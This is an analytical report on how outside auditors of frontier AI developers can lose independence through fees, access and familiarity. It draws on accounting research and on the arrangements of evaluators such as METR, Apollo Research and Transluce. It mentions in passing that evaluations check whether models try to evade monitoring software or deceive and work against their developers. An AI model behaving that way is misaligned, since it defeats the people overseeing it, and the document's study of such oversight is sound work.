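# Repeated audits of AI developers and how auditors lose their independence over time

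## Who audits AI developers and what it means for an auditor to be captured

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party checks the company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using nonpublic information, and issues a signed conclusion. Before 2026, no state or federal law in the United States required the companies that build the most capable AI models to be audited. Illinois enacted such a requirement in July 2026. A bill in Congress would extend it to the whole country, and six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by 31 December.

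The developer will usually choose and pay its auditor, and can rehire it the next year. Listed companies have had much the same arrangement with their accountants for generations. An old worry is that an auditor that was strict in its first audit of a company may be lenient by the tenth, even though nobody decided it should be, and that outsiders may not notice.

It is still unclear who will audit AI developers. A California statute of September 2026, reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), defines an AI auditor broadly enough to include individuals, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and corporations. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, expects former engineers from the big AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from the world's AI safety institutes to set up auditing firms. Accounting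 firms could also become auditors. A companion statute excuses licensed accountants from some of its rules for AI auditors if they meet certain conditions, according to *AB 1405* (2026), a legislative record kept by the California newsroom CalMatters.

### Audits and evaluations

The field uses its terms loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. Judging an auditor's independence requires distinguishing between two of them.

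An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, or whether it tries to evade the software that monitors it. An audit examines the company. The auditor may run or repeat evaluations, but also reads internal records and interviews staff to learn whether the company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results, and whether the decision to release the model followed the company's own rules.

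The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers both evaluation and auditing. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to evaluate its models for such risks. Separately, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company whose model did well on every test could still fail the audit, for instance because it released the model before finishing a review it had committed to in its framework, while a company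 with a dangerous model could pass if its framework allowed the release.

Commentators disagree about how deep the Illinois audit goes. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes it as relatively modest because the auditor verifies that the developer follows its own framework but does not judge the model's capabilities or whether the safeguards are adequate. The law firm Cooley expects more, including proof that measures against risk work in practice. The text of the act is closer to the modest reading. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Assessing the controls would show whether the company has put its framework into practice, but not whether the framework is strong enough.

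King compares a compliance check to a professor glancing at a student's essay to confirm that it answers the question. Assessing adequacy is closer to grading the essay's argument. This difference matters for capture because grading leaves far more room for judgement, and bias is easier to hide in a judgement than in a yes-or-no answer.

### Audit quality: finding a problem and reporting it

Most research on auditors starts from a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). Audit quality is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report that breach. Written as a product:

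audit quality = (chance of finding a problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

The chance that an auditor finds a breach depends on skill, effort and access. DeAngelo treated the chance that the auditor reports a breach it has found as the measure of its independence from that client. The definition includes "as the market judges it" because people who rely on an audit cannot watch it being done and have to estimate both chances. In an AI audit, a "breach" is a serious departure from the audit's criteria, such as the company skipping a safety test, and the people making these estimates include regulators and the public as well as investors.

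Either factor can fall over the years. In the following case, with invented numbers, a developer has one serious problem each year.

| | Chance of finding it | Chance of reporting it, once found | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Year 6, if the auditor has stopped looking hard | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Year 6, if the auditor has become reluctant to report | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

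In the second row, the auditor has come to rely on last year's files and checks less. In the third, it knows the company well and finds more than it ever did, but leaves more than half of what it finds out of the report. Both fail to report the problem 64 times in 100, so readers of the published reports cannot tell them apart. A new auditor would help in the second row because it would examine the company afresh. Replacing the auditor in the third row would lose its knowledge of the company, so it is better to change what the auditor gains or loses by reporting problems.

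The decline also makes a clean report weaker evidence that the developer has no serious problem. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance of such a problem, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. A clean report should lower the regulator's estimate to about 32% in year 1, but only to about 39% in year 6. If the regulator still gives the reports as much weight as it did in year 1, it will trust the developer more than the evidence justifies.

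Stable quality can also mislead, because an auditor's growing knowledge can hide its loss of independence. If its chance of finding the problem rose to 0.80 while its chance of reporting it fell to 0.675, its quality would still be 0.54, the same as in year 1.

### Capture and its three routes

Independence is an auditor's freedom to report what it finds, regardless of what the developer would prefer. An auditor is captured when its findings or reports are biased towards the interests of the developer it audits, whether or not it intends this. Capture can happen without bribery or lying, and a captured auditor may believe everything in its reports.

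Capture is also different from poor work. Missed problems are weak evidence of capture by themselves, because any missed problem favors the developer, whatever the cause, and an overstretched auditor will miss problems at every company it audits. A better test is whether the auditor would have treated the same evidence differently at a company where it had nothing to gain or lose.

Money is the most obvious route to capture. An auditor that expects to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid a finding that would end the relationship. The Illinois act bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result, but the prospect of next year's contract remains. Money mostly affects what the auditor reports, but a low fee can also reduce what the auditor finds by paying for too few hours of work.

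AI auditors also depend on developers for access, a problem less familiar from accounting. They can do little without unreleased models, internal test results and staff who will explain them. Under the Illinois act, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may protect trade secrets and security by restricting note-taking and copying and by requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises. These restrictions are reasonable because a leaked model could do great harm. They also give the developer considerable discretion over how difficult the work is, and an auditor that has made trouble may find them applied more strictly the next time. Auditing for free does not remove this pressure, because a nonprofit whose researchers want early access to the next model could still be denied it.

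Familiarity erodes independence more slowly. People who meet every year come to trust each other, and an auditor comes to see the developer's choices as the developer's staff see them. Auditors also have a reason to stand by their earlier conclusions. If an auditor accepted the company's excuse for a missing safety test in year 2, calling the same gap a violation in year 4 would mean admitting that the year 2 report was wrong. Familiarity can therefore lower both of DeAngelo's factors. It can also raise the first, because an auditor that knows where a company keeps its records spends less time looking for them. Evidence is needed to determine whether this gain outweighs the loss.

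### Who must have an audit, and from when

The rules of 2026 differ in force and in reach. Only the Illinois act both binds developers and is already law.

| Measure | Who is covered | What it provides | Dates and frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (SB 315) | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Audit of compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
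| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Criteria for designating auditors; no duty to have an audit | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Public registry; no duty to have an audit | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Audit of compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly, from one year after enactment | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
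| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate, on top of the yearly audit | Every six months | Same bill |
| White House accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Hiring of an external auditor | By 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit | Voluntary |

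Both the Illinois act and the federal bill define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the size threshold, whichever is later. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

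California's two laws help create a supply of auditors, but neither requires developers to hire them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The statute expressly allows developers to operate without hiring one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 adds a registry of auditors, and from 2029 only those listed in it may sell audits of compliance with state law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that this was a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws on the day they were signed but said it would rather see independent technical assessments required at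 the federal level.

The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would do that. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the present term ends on 3 January 2027. The thresholds and the yearly audit are in the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The six-month interval for very large developers comes from King, who writes that an IVO would send its findings to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. King also points out that a laboratory that spent well over $10 billion before selling anything would escape the adequacy assessment, because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure. Under the Illinois threshold, which counts revenue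 alone, the same laboratory would avoid the audit altogether.

If the bill did pass, the Illinois audits might never begin. It would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the clause's targets. The Illinois act also allows for federal rules to take over. A developer can comply with it by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, if that law requires audits at least as strict.

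The White House accord is the weakest of the measures as written and the first to take effect. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported its launch on 29 September. Its four commitments had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are now to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it is supposed to meet. The auditor may well help write those standards, which would make it harder for the auditor to declare them inadequate later.

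An auditor that reports more often also accumulates repeat audits of the same client faster. A firm that began yearly audits in Illinois in 2028 and kept its client would sign its tenth report in 2037, nine years after its first. An IVO that reported every six months would reach its tenth report four and a half years after its first.

### Financial auditing as evidence, and its limits

No developer has yet had ten audits under any of these rules, so evidence about long relationships has to come from other fields, of which financial auditing is the closest. A company pays a private accounting firm, which returns every year to audit its accounts and signs an opinion that strangers rely on. Researchers can follow thousands of these pairs over decades and compare clean opinions with the frauds, bankruptcies and corrected accounts that followed. Since 2002 the United States has also had a Public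 Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work, giving researchers a second view of audit quality. Studies of environmental inspectors include experiments, which are rare in accounting, where researchers changed the auditors' incentives and observed the effects.

The new laws also borrow from accounting. The Illinois act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" and for the signature of a lead auditor, both of which are accounting practices. AI auditors who depend on a client should face the same kinds of pressure as financial auditors, but the pressure may be stronger or weaker because AI auditing differs from financial auditing in four ways.

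AI auditors have very few potential clients. Six companies signed the accord, and the thresholds in the Illinois act and the federal bill exclude nearly all other AI firms. An auditor with two clients could lose half its income over one hostile report, whereas a large accounting firm with thousands of clients would hardly be affected by losing one. Having so few developers also makes capture harder to prove, because no statistical test will show whether a run of lenient reports is due to bias or luck.

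Few auditors are qualified to audit AI developers. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. Many of those people work for the developers or used to, so some auditors will be checking former colleagues. King and the NYU Stern Center both expect the supply of auditors to grow once there is a market for audits. Until then, the shortage gives auditors some protection, because a developer with no alternative cannot easily threaten to dismiss its auditor, but a regulator will also have trouble replacing an auditor that has been captured.

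AI auditors have few settled standards comparable to the extensive rules accountants use to check how a sale or a debt is recorded. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks are key. In a compliance audit, much of the standard comes from the developer's own framework, which the developer may revise as long as it publishes and justifies any material change. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could differ widely on that. California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the same day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to plan their work without them. Where rules are vague, an auditor can soften a finding without breaking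 any of them, and an outsider who suspects capture has no fixed standard for judging whether the audit was biased.

**Systems that change between audits.** A developer may release or substantially modify several models between yearly audits, and each may have abilities that the last audit didn't cover. A company's accounts for a past year, by contrast, don't change while the auditor examines them, and the next year's take much the same form. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. Rapid change weakens the case for keeping an auditor with long tenure (many consecutive years with the same client), because what it learned about last year's model quickly loses value. Yet that auditor may be the only outsider able to keep up with the developer. Change also makes comparisons over time unreliable. If an auditor reports nine deviations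 in one year and three in the next, the developer may have improved, the old tests may miss deviations in the new models, or the auditor may have started to ignore deviations.

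## Estimating what an auditor loses if the client leaves

A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another firm next year. How much this threat worries the auditor depends on how much more it earns from this client than it could earn by assigning the same staff to other work. If the difference is zero, the auditor loses no money when the client leaves, so it can report what it likes. *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981), a companion to the paper that defined audit quality, explains why competition between auditors does not keep the difference close to zero.

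### DeAngelo's model

When a client changes auditors, the new auditor pays a one-off start-up cost, K, to learn how the client keeps its records and makes its decisions. The client pays a switching cost, S, for its staff to brief the new auditor and, at an AI company, to vet it before it sees anything secret. The current auditor (the incumbent) has already paid K, and the client avoids S by keeping the incumbent.

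Any auditor spends A dollars on an ordinary year's audit, and the client needs an audit every year indefinitely. Rival auditors have the same costs and bid for a new client until the winner expects no profit over the whole relationship. A dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today, where r is the discount rate.

Let F be an auditor's fee in its first year with a client and P its fee in each later year. In a later year the client can keep the incumbent and pay P, or switch and pay F + S. From the year after that, it would pay P either way. The incumbent charges as much as it can without driving the client away, so

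P = F + S

The bidding supplies a second equation. In year 1 the winner receives F and spends A + K. From year 2 it makes P − A a year, a stream worth (P − A)/r in year 1. Bidders cut F until the first year's loss cancels the later profit:

(F − A − K) + (P − A)/r = 0

Replacing F with P − S and collecting terms gives (P − A)(1 + 1/r) = K + S, and therefore

P − A = (K + S) r/(1 + r)

This is the incumbent's quasi-rent, the yearly profit it earns above its avoidable costs because replacing it is expensive. An auditor that has finished this year's work and is deciding what to write still has every later year's quasi-rent ahead of it. Dividing the yearly figure by r gives the value of that future profit:

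V = (K + S)/(1 + r)

Suppose a yearly audit of an AI developer costs $2.0m, the start-up cost K is $1.0m, the client's switching cost S is $0.5m, and r is 10%. The quasi-rent is then about $0.14m a year, and V is about $1.36m. The winning auditor bids only about $1.64m for the first audit, which costs it $3.0m including the start-up cost. Its later fee is about $2.14m, which is $0.5m more than a rival's opening bid. The client has no reason to leave, because switching would cost it the same $0.5m.

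V depends mainly on the cost of starting again. The yearly cost of the audit does not enter into it, so an expensive audit puts no more profit at risk than a cheap one if both auditors are equally easy to replace. The discount rate hardly matters either, and at 20% V would be $1.25m. In AI auditing, the cost of starting again could be high. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the worry that an auditor shared by several AI companies might carry information from one to another. A developer with that worry will be reluctant to let a second firm in, which raises S.

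K includes only spending that the incumbent doesn't have to repeat. If a developer's systems change so fast that any auditor must relearn half of them every year, half of K becomes part of A, and V falls to about $0.91m. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had yet shown a significant learning curve in auditing. Without one, K would be close to zero, and V would be about $0.45m, all of it from the client's switching cost.

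In this model, V is the same after the ninth audit as after the second, so the model alone gives no reason to expect more leniency in the tenth. V grows only if replacing the auditor becomes more expensive, for example because the developer has built its internal reporting around the auditor's tools. If this permanently raised S from $0.5m to $1.5m, V would rise to about $2.27m.

### Why the first audit is cheap

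Accountants call it low-balling when an auditor bids below cost on a first audit because it expects to profit from later ones. Regulators in the 1970s saw this as a threat to independence because they thought an auditor with a loss to recover would avoid upsetting its client.

DeAngelo replied that the low fee results from the later profits and is not a separate source of pressure. By the time the auditor decides what to report, it has already lost the $1.36m on the first audit and cannot recover it, so only the $1.36m still to come can influence the report. An auditor paid the full $3.0m for its first audit would face the same temptation afterwards if it expected the same later profits.

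A ban on cheap first audits could make the problem worse. Suppose a regulator forbade first-year fees below the full cost of $3.0m. A client that left its auditor would then have to pay $3.0m plus its own switching costs of $0.5m, so the incumbent could charge up to $3.5m for an audit that costs $2.0m. The incumbent's quasi-rent would rise to $1.5m a year, and V to $15m. A real developer would bargain for a lower fee, but the rule would still protect incumbents from the low bids that keep their profits down.

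DeAngelo's argument assumes that auditors ignore money they have already lost. A partner who persuaded colleagues to accept a $1.36m loss may find this hard, because those colleagues will want the client to become profitable. In the model, the loss equals V, so a regulator that collected auditors' first-year fees and costs could estimate what they expect to earn later.

Simon and Francis's *The Effects of Auditor Change on Audit Fees* (1988) found that American companies that changed auditors paid about 24% less than comparable companies in the first year and about 15% less in each of the next two, with fees back to normal by the fourth. Craswell and Francis's *Pricing Initial Audit Engagements* (1999) found a first-year discount in Australia only when a client moved up from a smaller auditor to one of the eight largest. These results are consistent with low-balling but don't prove it, because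 researchers see fees but not costs, and a discounted fee may still cover the cost of the work. The American discount also lasted three years, whereas in the model fees rise to their permanent level in the second year.

In *Audit Pricing and Independence* (1990), Magee and Tseng questioned whether V gives the client much power, since a client gains by leaving only if the next auditor would report something different. If every competent auditor would report the same breach, a client that dismisses the first one pays S and gets the same finding. On this view, the threat to independence arises where auditors' judgements differ. They can differ in AI auditing, where experts can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, so a developer has some hope of finding an auditor who agrees with it.

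It also matters who can end the relationship. Lee and Gu's *Low Balling, Legal Liability and Auditor Independence* (1998) models a company whose owners hire the auditor to check on its managers. In this model, the auditor's later profits help keep it honest, because the owners can take them away if they discover it colluded with the managers. The same $1.36m could therefore make an AI auditor lenient if the developer's executives control reappointment, or strict if someone who wants strict audits controls it.

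### When leaving out a finding pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious breach and could leave it out of the report. Doing so pays when

p × V > d × (L + C)

Here p is how much an adverse report raises the auditor's chance of losing the client, and d is the chance that somebody exposes the omission. L is the penalty that follows, such as a fine or damages, and C is the profit the auditor then loses from its other clients.

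If V is $1.36m, p is 50% and d is 10%, the auditor gains an expected $0.68m by staying silent. L and C together must come to at least $6.8m, five times the profit at risk, to outweigh that gain, because the auditor has only a 10% chance of being caught.

DeAngelo relied on C to keep large accounting firms honest. A firm with many clients could lose quasi-rents from all of them if one scandal ruins its reputation, and Simunic and Stein describe the total at risk as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats the spread of an auditor's fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

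An AI auditor can offer only a small bond. The following figures assume that each client is worth $1.36m to the auditor and that every other client leaves once an omission becomes public.

| Number of clients | C | Penalty L needed to deter the omission | Each client's share of audit revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $6.8m | 100% |
| 2 | $1.4m | $5.5m | 50% |
| 5 | $5.5m | $1.4m | 20% |
| 6 | $6.8m | 0 | 17% |
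| 10 | $12.3m | 0 | 10% |

If only five developers need an audit, even an auditor that won the whole market would have just four other clients to lose. If three auditors shared the five developers, each would have one or two clients and a C of at most $1.4m. Raising the profit on each client would not help, because V and C would grow together. With equal clients and no penalty, the auditor stays honest only if it has more than 1 + p/d clients, which is six in this example. By contrast, an accounting firm with 200 such clients would lose about $27m if a scandal drove away a tenth of its other clients.

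These figures are probably too favorable to AI auditors, because other clients may not leave after a scandal. Arruñada explains that a healthy company wants to leave because lenders and investors who hear of the scandal will trust the company's own accounts less. It will change auditors or demand a lower fee. A company in trouble instead wants a compliant auditor that outsiders still believe is independent. AI developers that buy an audit only because a statute requires one may not care about the auditor's reputation, as long as regulators keep accepting its signature. Most of C would then depend on whether a regulator disqualifies the auditor.

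In a small market, an auditor that publishes an honest but damaging report can lose more than one client. The few other developers will soon hear about the report, and some of them may choose a more lenient auditor. The left side of the condition should then include part of the profit from those clients too.

Few auditors work through such a calculation before they sign, and many would report a breach even if doing so lost them money. The condition therefore shows how strong the temptation is but doesn't predict what any particular auditor will do. An auditor can also give in without hiding anything. Arruñada notes that it may make no effort to discover problems it doesn't want to report, which also lowers d, since its files will contain no damning memo.

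The evidence on whether accountants favor their most valuable clients is less alarming than the arithmetic suggests. In *Does Size Matter?* (2000), Reynolds and Francis studied individual offices of the five largest American accounting firms and found that they reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the office. A likely explanation is that a failed audit of a large client brings bigger lawsuits and more damage to the firm's reputation, so L and C rise with V. AI auditors have so far faced little comparable litigation.

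### Consulting income

An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits stands to lose both contracts. Suppose the advice brings in $0.1m a year more than the same staff could earn elsewhere, and that rival bidders for the audit could not count on getting this work. At a 10% discount rate, the consulting raises V by $1.0m to $2.36m. Deterring an omission now takes $11.8m in penalties and lost business, up from $6.8m.

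The best-known case is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25m from auditing Enron and $27m from providing it with other services. Andersen had more than 2,000 other listed clients, and Enron brought in well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, this should have made the firm very hard to sway, but the partners in charge of the Enron account had a much larger share of their income and standing at stake than the firm did. V should therefore be calculated for those partners as well as for the firm.

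Research on consulting fees gave mixed results. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of managed earnings at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail. Congress acted before the question was settled, and in 2002 it barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

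### Who pays the AI evaluators

The organizations most likely to become AI auditors, or to supply auditors with staff, now evaluate AI models for the big developers. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 in January 2026 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. These organizations mostly do evaluations and not yet full audits, but their work shows what an outside party in this field could lose.

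METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing, in the form of tokens, from the companies whose models it studies.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

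In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) reported that it had raised money from investors, would keep some philanthropic support, and was setting up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. It intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. If a developer that Apollo evaluates also bought the software, that income would belong in V, just as an accountant's consulting fees do.

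Less is known about commercial evaluators such as Irregular, a security company that has assessed OpenAI's models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) states that OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money, computing credits or both, that some decline it, and that it never depends on the results. OpenAI did not give amounts, and the contract excerpts it published make the terms of the agreement confidential. An outsider therefore cannot work out how much such a firm would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

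### Access as a form of income

V is positive even for an evaluator that accepts no fees. If it loses a developer, it loses free computing, early access to new models, and the publicity from reporting on a widely discussed model. These also attract donors and good researchers. Suppose a developer's computing credits save a nonprofit $0.4m a year. At a 10% discount rate, they are worth $4.0m, nearly three times what the paid auditor in the earlier example stood to lose. METR is in a safer position than this example suggests because several developers supply it and donors pay its salaries, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model.

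Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them future access. So far developers have also been able to use no evaluator at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer that drops a voluntary evaluator doesn't have to find and brief a replacement, so it avoids the switching cost that gives DeAngelo's incumbent some protection. The Illinois audit duty will change this for the developers it covers, which will have to replace any auditor they dismiss.

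Arrangements made since September 2026 give outside evaluators more access, so they have more to lose if a client leaves. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed that month to letting outside evaluators see their training, testing and deployment much as employees do. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

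One of the four is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab whose staff are due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the individual staff and decides on any request for further access. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not agreed the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while the second, more valuable engagement is not yet settled. It has kept some protection, because it will publish which requests OpenAI refused and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

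A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access without ending the relationship. Apollo Research planned a pilot that would put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four areas of study, including training and OpenAI's internal use of its models. By early December, Apollo was complaining that the scope had shrunk so much that it might not be able to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

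Whoever is right about the agreement, Apollo complained publicly within three weeks of announcing the pilot. An evaluator desperate to keep its access would be unlikely to do that. Apollo could complain because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an evaluator might have had to choose between publishing a thin report and publishing none.

### Control over publication

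Contract terms can suppress a finding even if the evaluator wants to report it. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor discovers by using them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical-minded groups, including METR and Apollo, have published reports after such a review. The newer Transluce agreement is looser, giving Transluce editorial control and letting OpenAI request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

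Some secrecy is unavoidable in this work, but it lowers d, the chance that anyone exposes an omission, because a reader who sees only the approved text cannot tell what the evaluator left out. If d fell from 10% to 5% in the earlier example, the penalties and lost business needed to deter an omission would double to $13.6m.

Evaluators have tried to standardize these terms themselves. Eight organizations, including METR, Transluce and Brundage's employer, AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars pay that depends on the results. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions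 of its OpenAI pilot.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, applies stricter conditions to evaluators who work inside a company. It asks that they have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Read strictly, this would stop an evaluator from selling the developer monitoring software on any scale while its staff work there.

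Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 does not address developers who use future access as leverage. Job offers matter because they affect the person who writes the report. Bak-Coleman imagines a developer offering an evaluator four times his salary during the evaluation. The evaluator's V might be larger than his employer's, and disclosing the organization's income would not reveal it. Shares create a similar conflict even if the client never leaves. Many AI experts own stock in frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may find it difficult to sell quickly.

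The objection about access is harder for any standard of this kind to address. Evaluators can promise to disclose that they depend on a developer, but their access next year is guaranteed only if the developer promises it or a law requires it.

### The ceiling on income from one client

Other fields limit an auditor's dependence on any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay within either limit, because there are so few frontier developers, and suggest a higher one may be necessary.

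If all clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each one below 15% of its audit revenue, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that won all six at equal fees would still get almost 17% of its audit revenue from each.

An auditor could meet the limit by earning money elsewhere. If it had two developers as clients, each paying the $2.14m fee from the example, it would need about $10m a year from other customers to bring each below 15% of its revenue, and about $17m to bring each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing AI companies that are not at the frontier, or doing work other than audits. A large accounting firm could meet the limit immediately, while a specialist evaluator might have to build a second business several times the size of its auditing practice. If that business sold services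 to the same developers, their share of its revenue would rise again.

A higher limit would let specialists qualify, but share of revenue is a poor measure of what an auditor has to lose. An auditor that earns 20% of its revenue from a client at an ordinary profit could lose that client without much harm, while one that earns 5% might depend on the client for most of its profit. METR takes no fees from developers, so its share would be zero and it would pass any such test. A regulator that wanted to know how much METR could lose from each developer would also have to count the free tokens and the research METR could not do without that developer's models.

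## Judging what happens to audits as the years pass

The profit at stake in DeAngelo's model does not grow over the years, but the people doing the audit learn how the client works and get used to it.

*Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) sets out two opposing predictions. The first is that an auditor that knows its client well will notice problems sooner. The second is that it will become reluctant to confront the client, and so complacent that it reuses the previous year's procedures when new problems arise. Both effects can occur in the same relationship, so the practical question is which is larger in which years.

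### Accounting firms that clients could keep indefinitely

Most of the large studies come from places and periods in which a company could keep its auditor as long as it liked. *Audit-firm tenure and the quality of financial reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compares clients of the six largest accounting firms, matched by industry and size, on two indirect measures of the quality of their accounts. Companies in their second or third year with an auditor had lower-quality accounts than those in years four to eight. Companies that had kept their auditor for nine years or more showed no sign of a decline.

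Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found a similar pattern in fraud. They compared companies that had been caught reporting fraudulently between 1990 and 2001 with similar companies that had not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and they found no evidence that it became more likely after many years.

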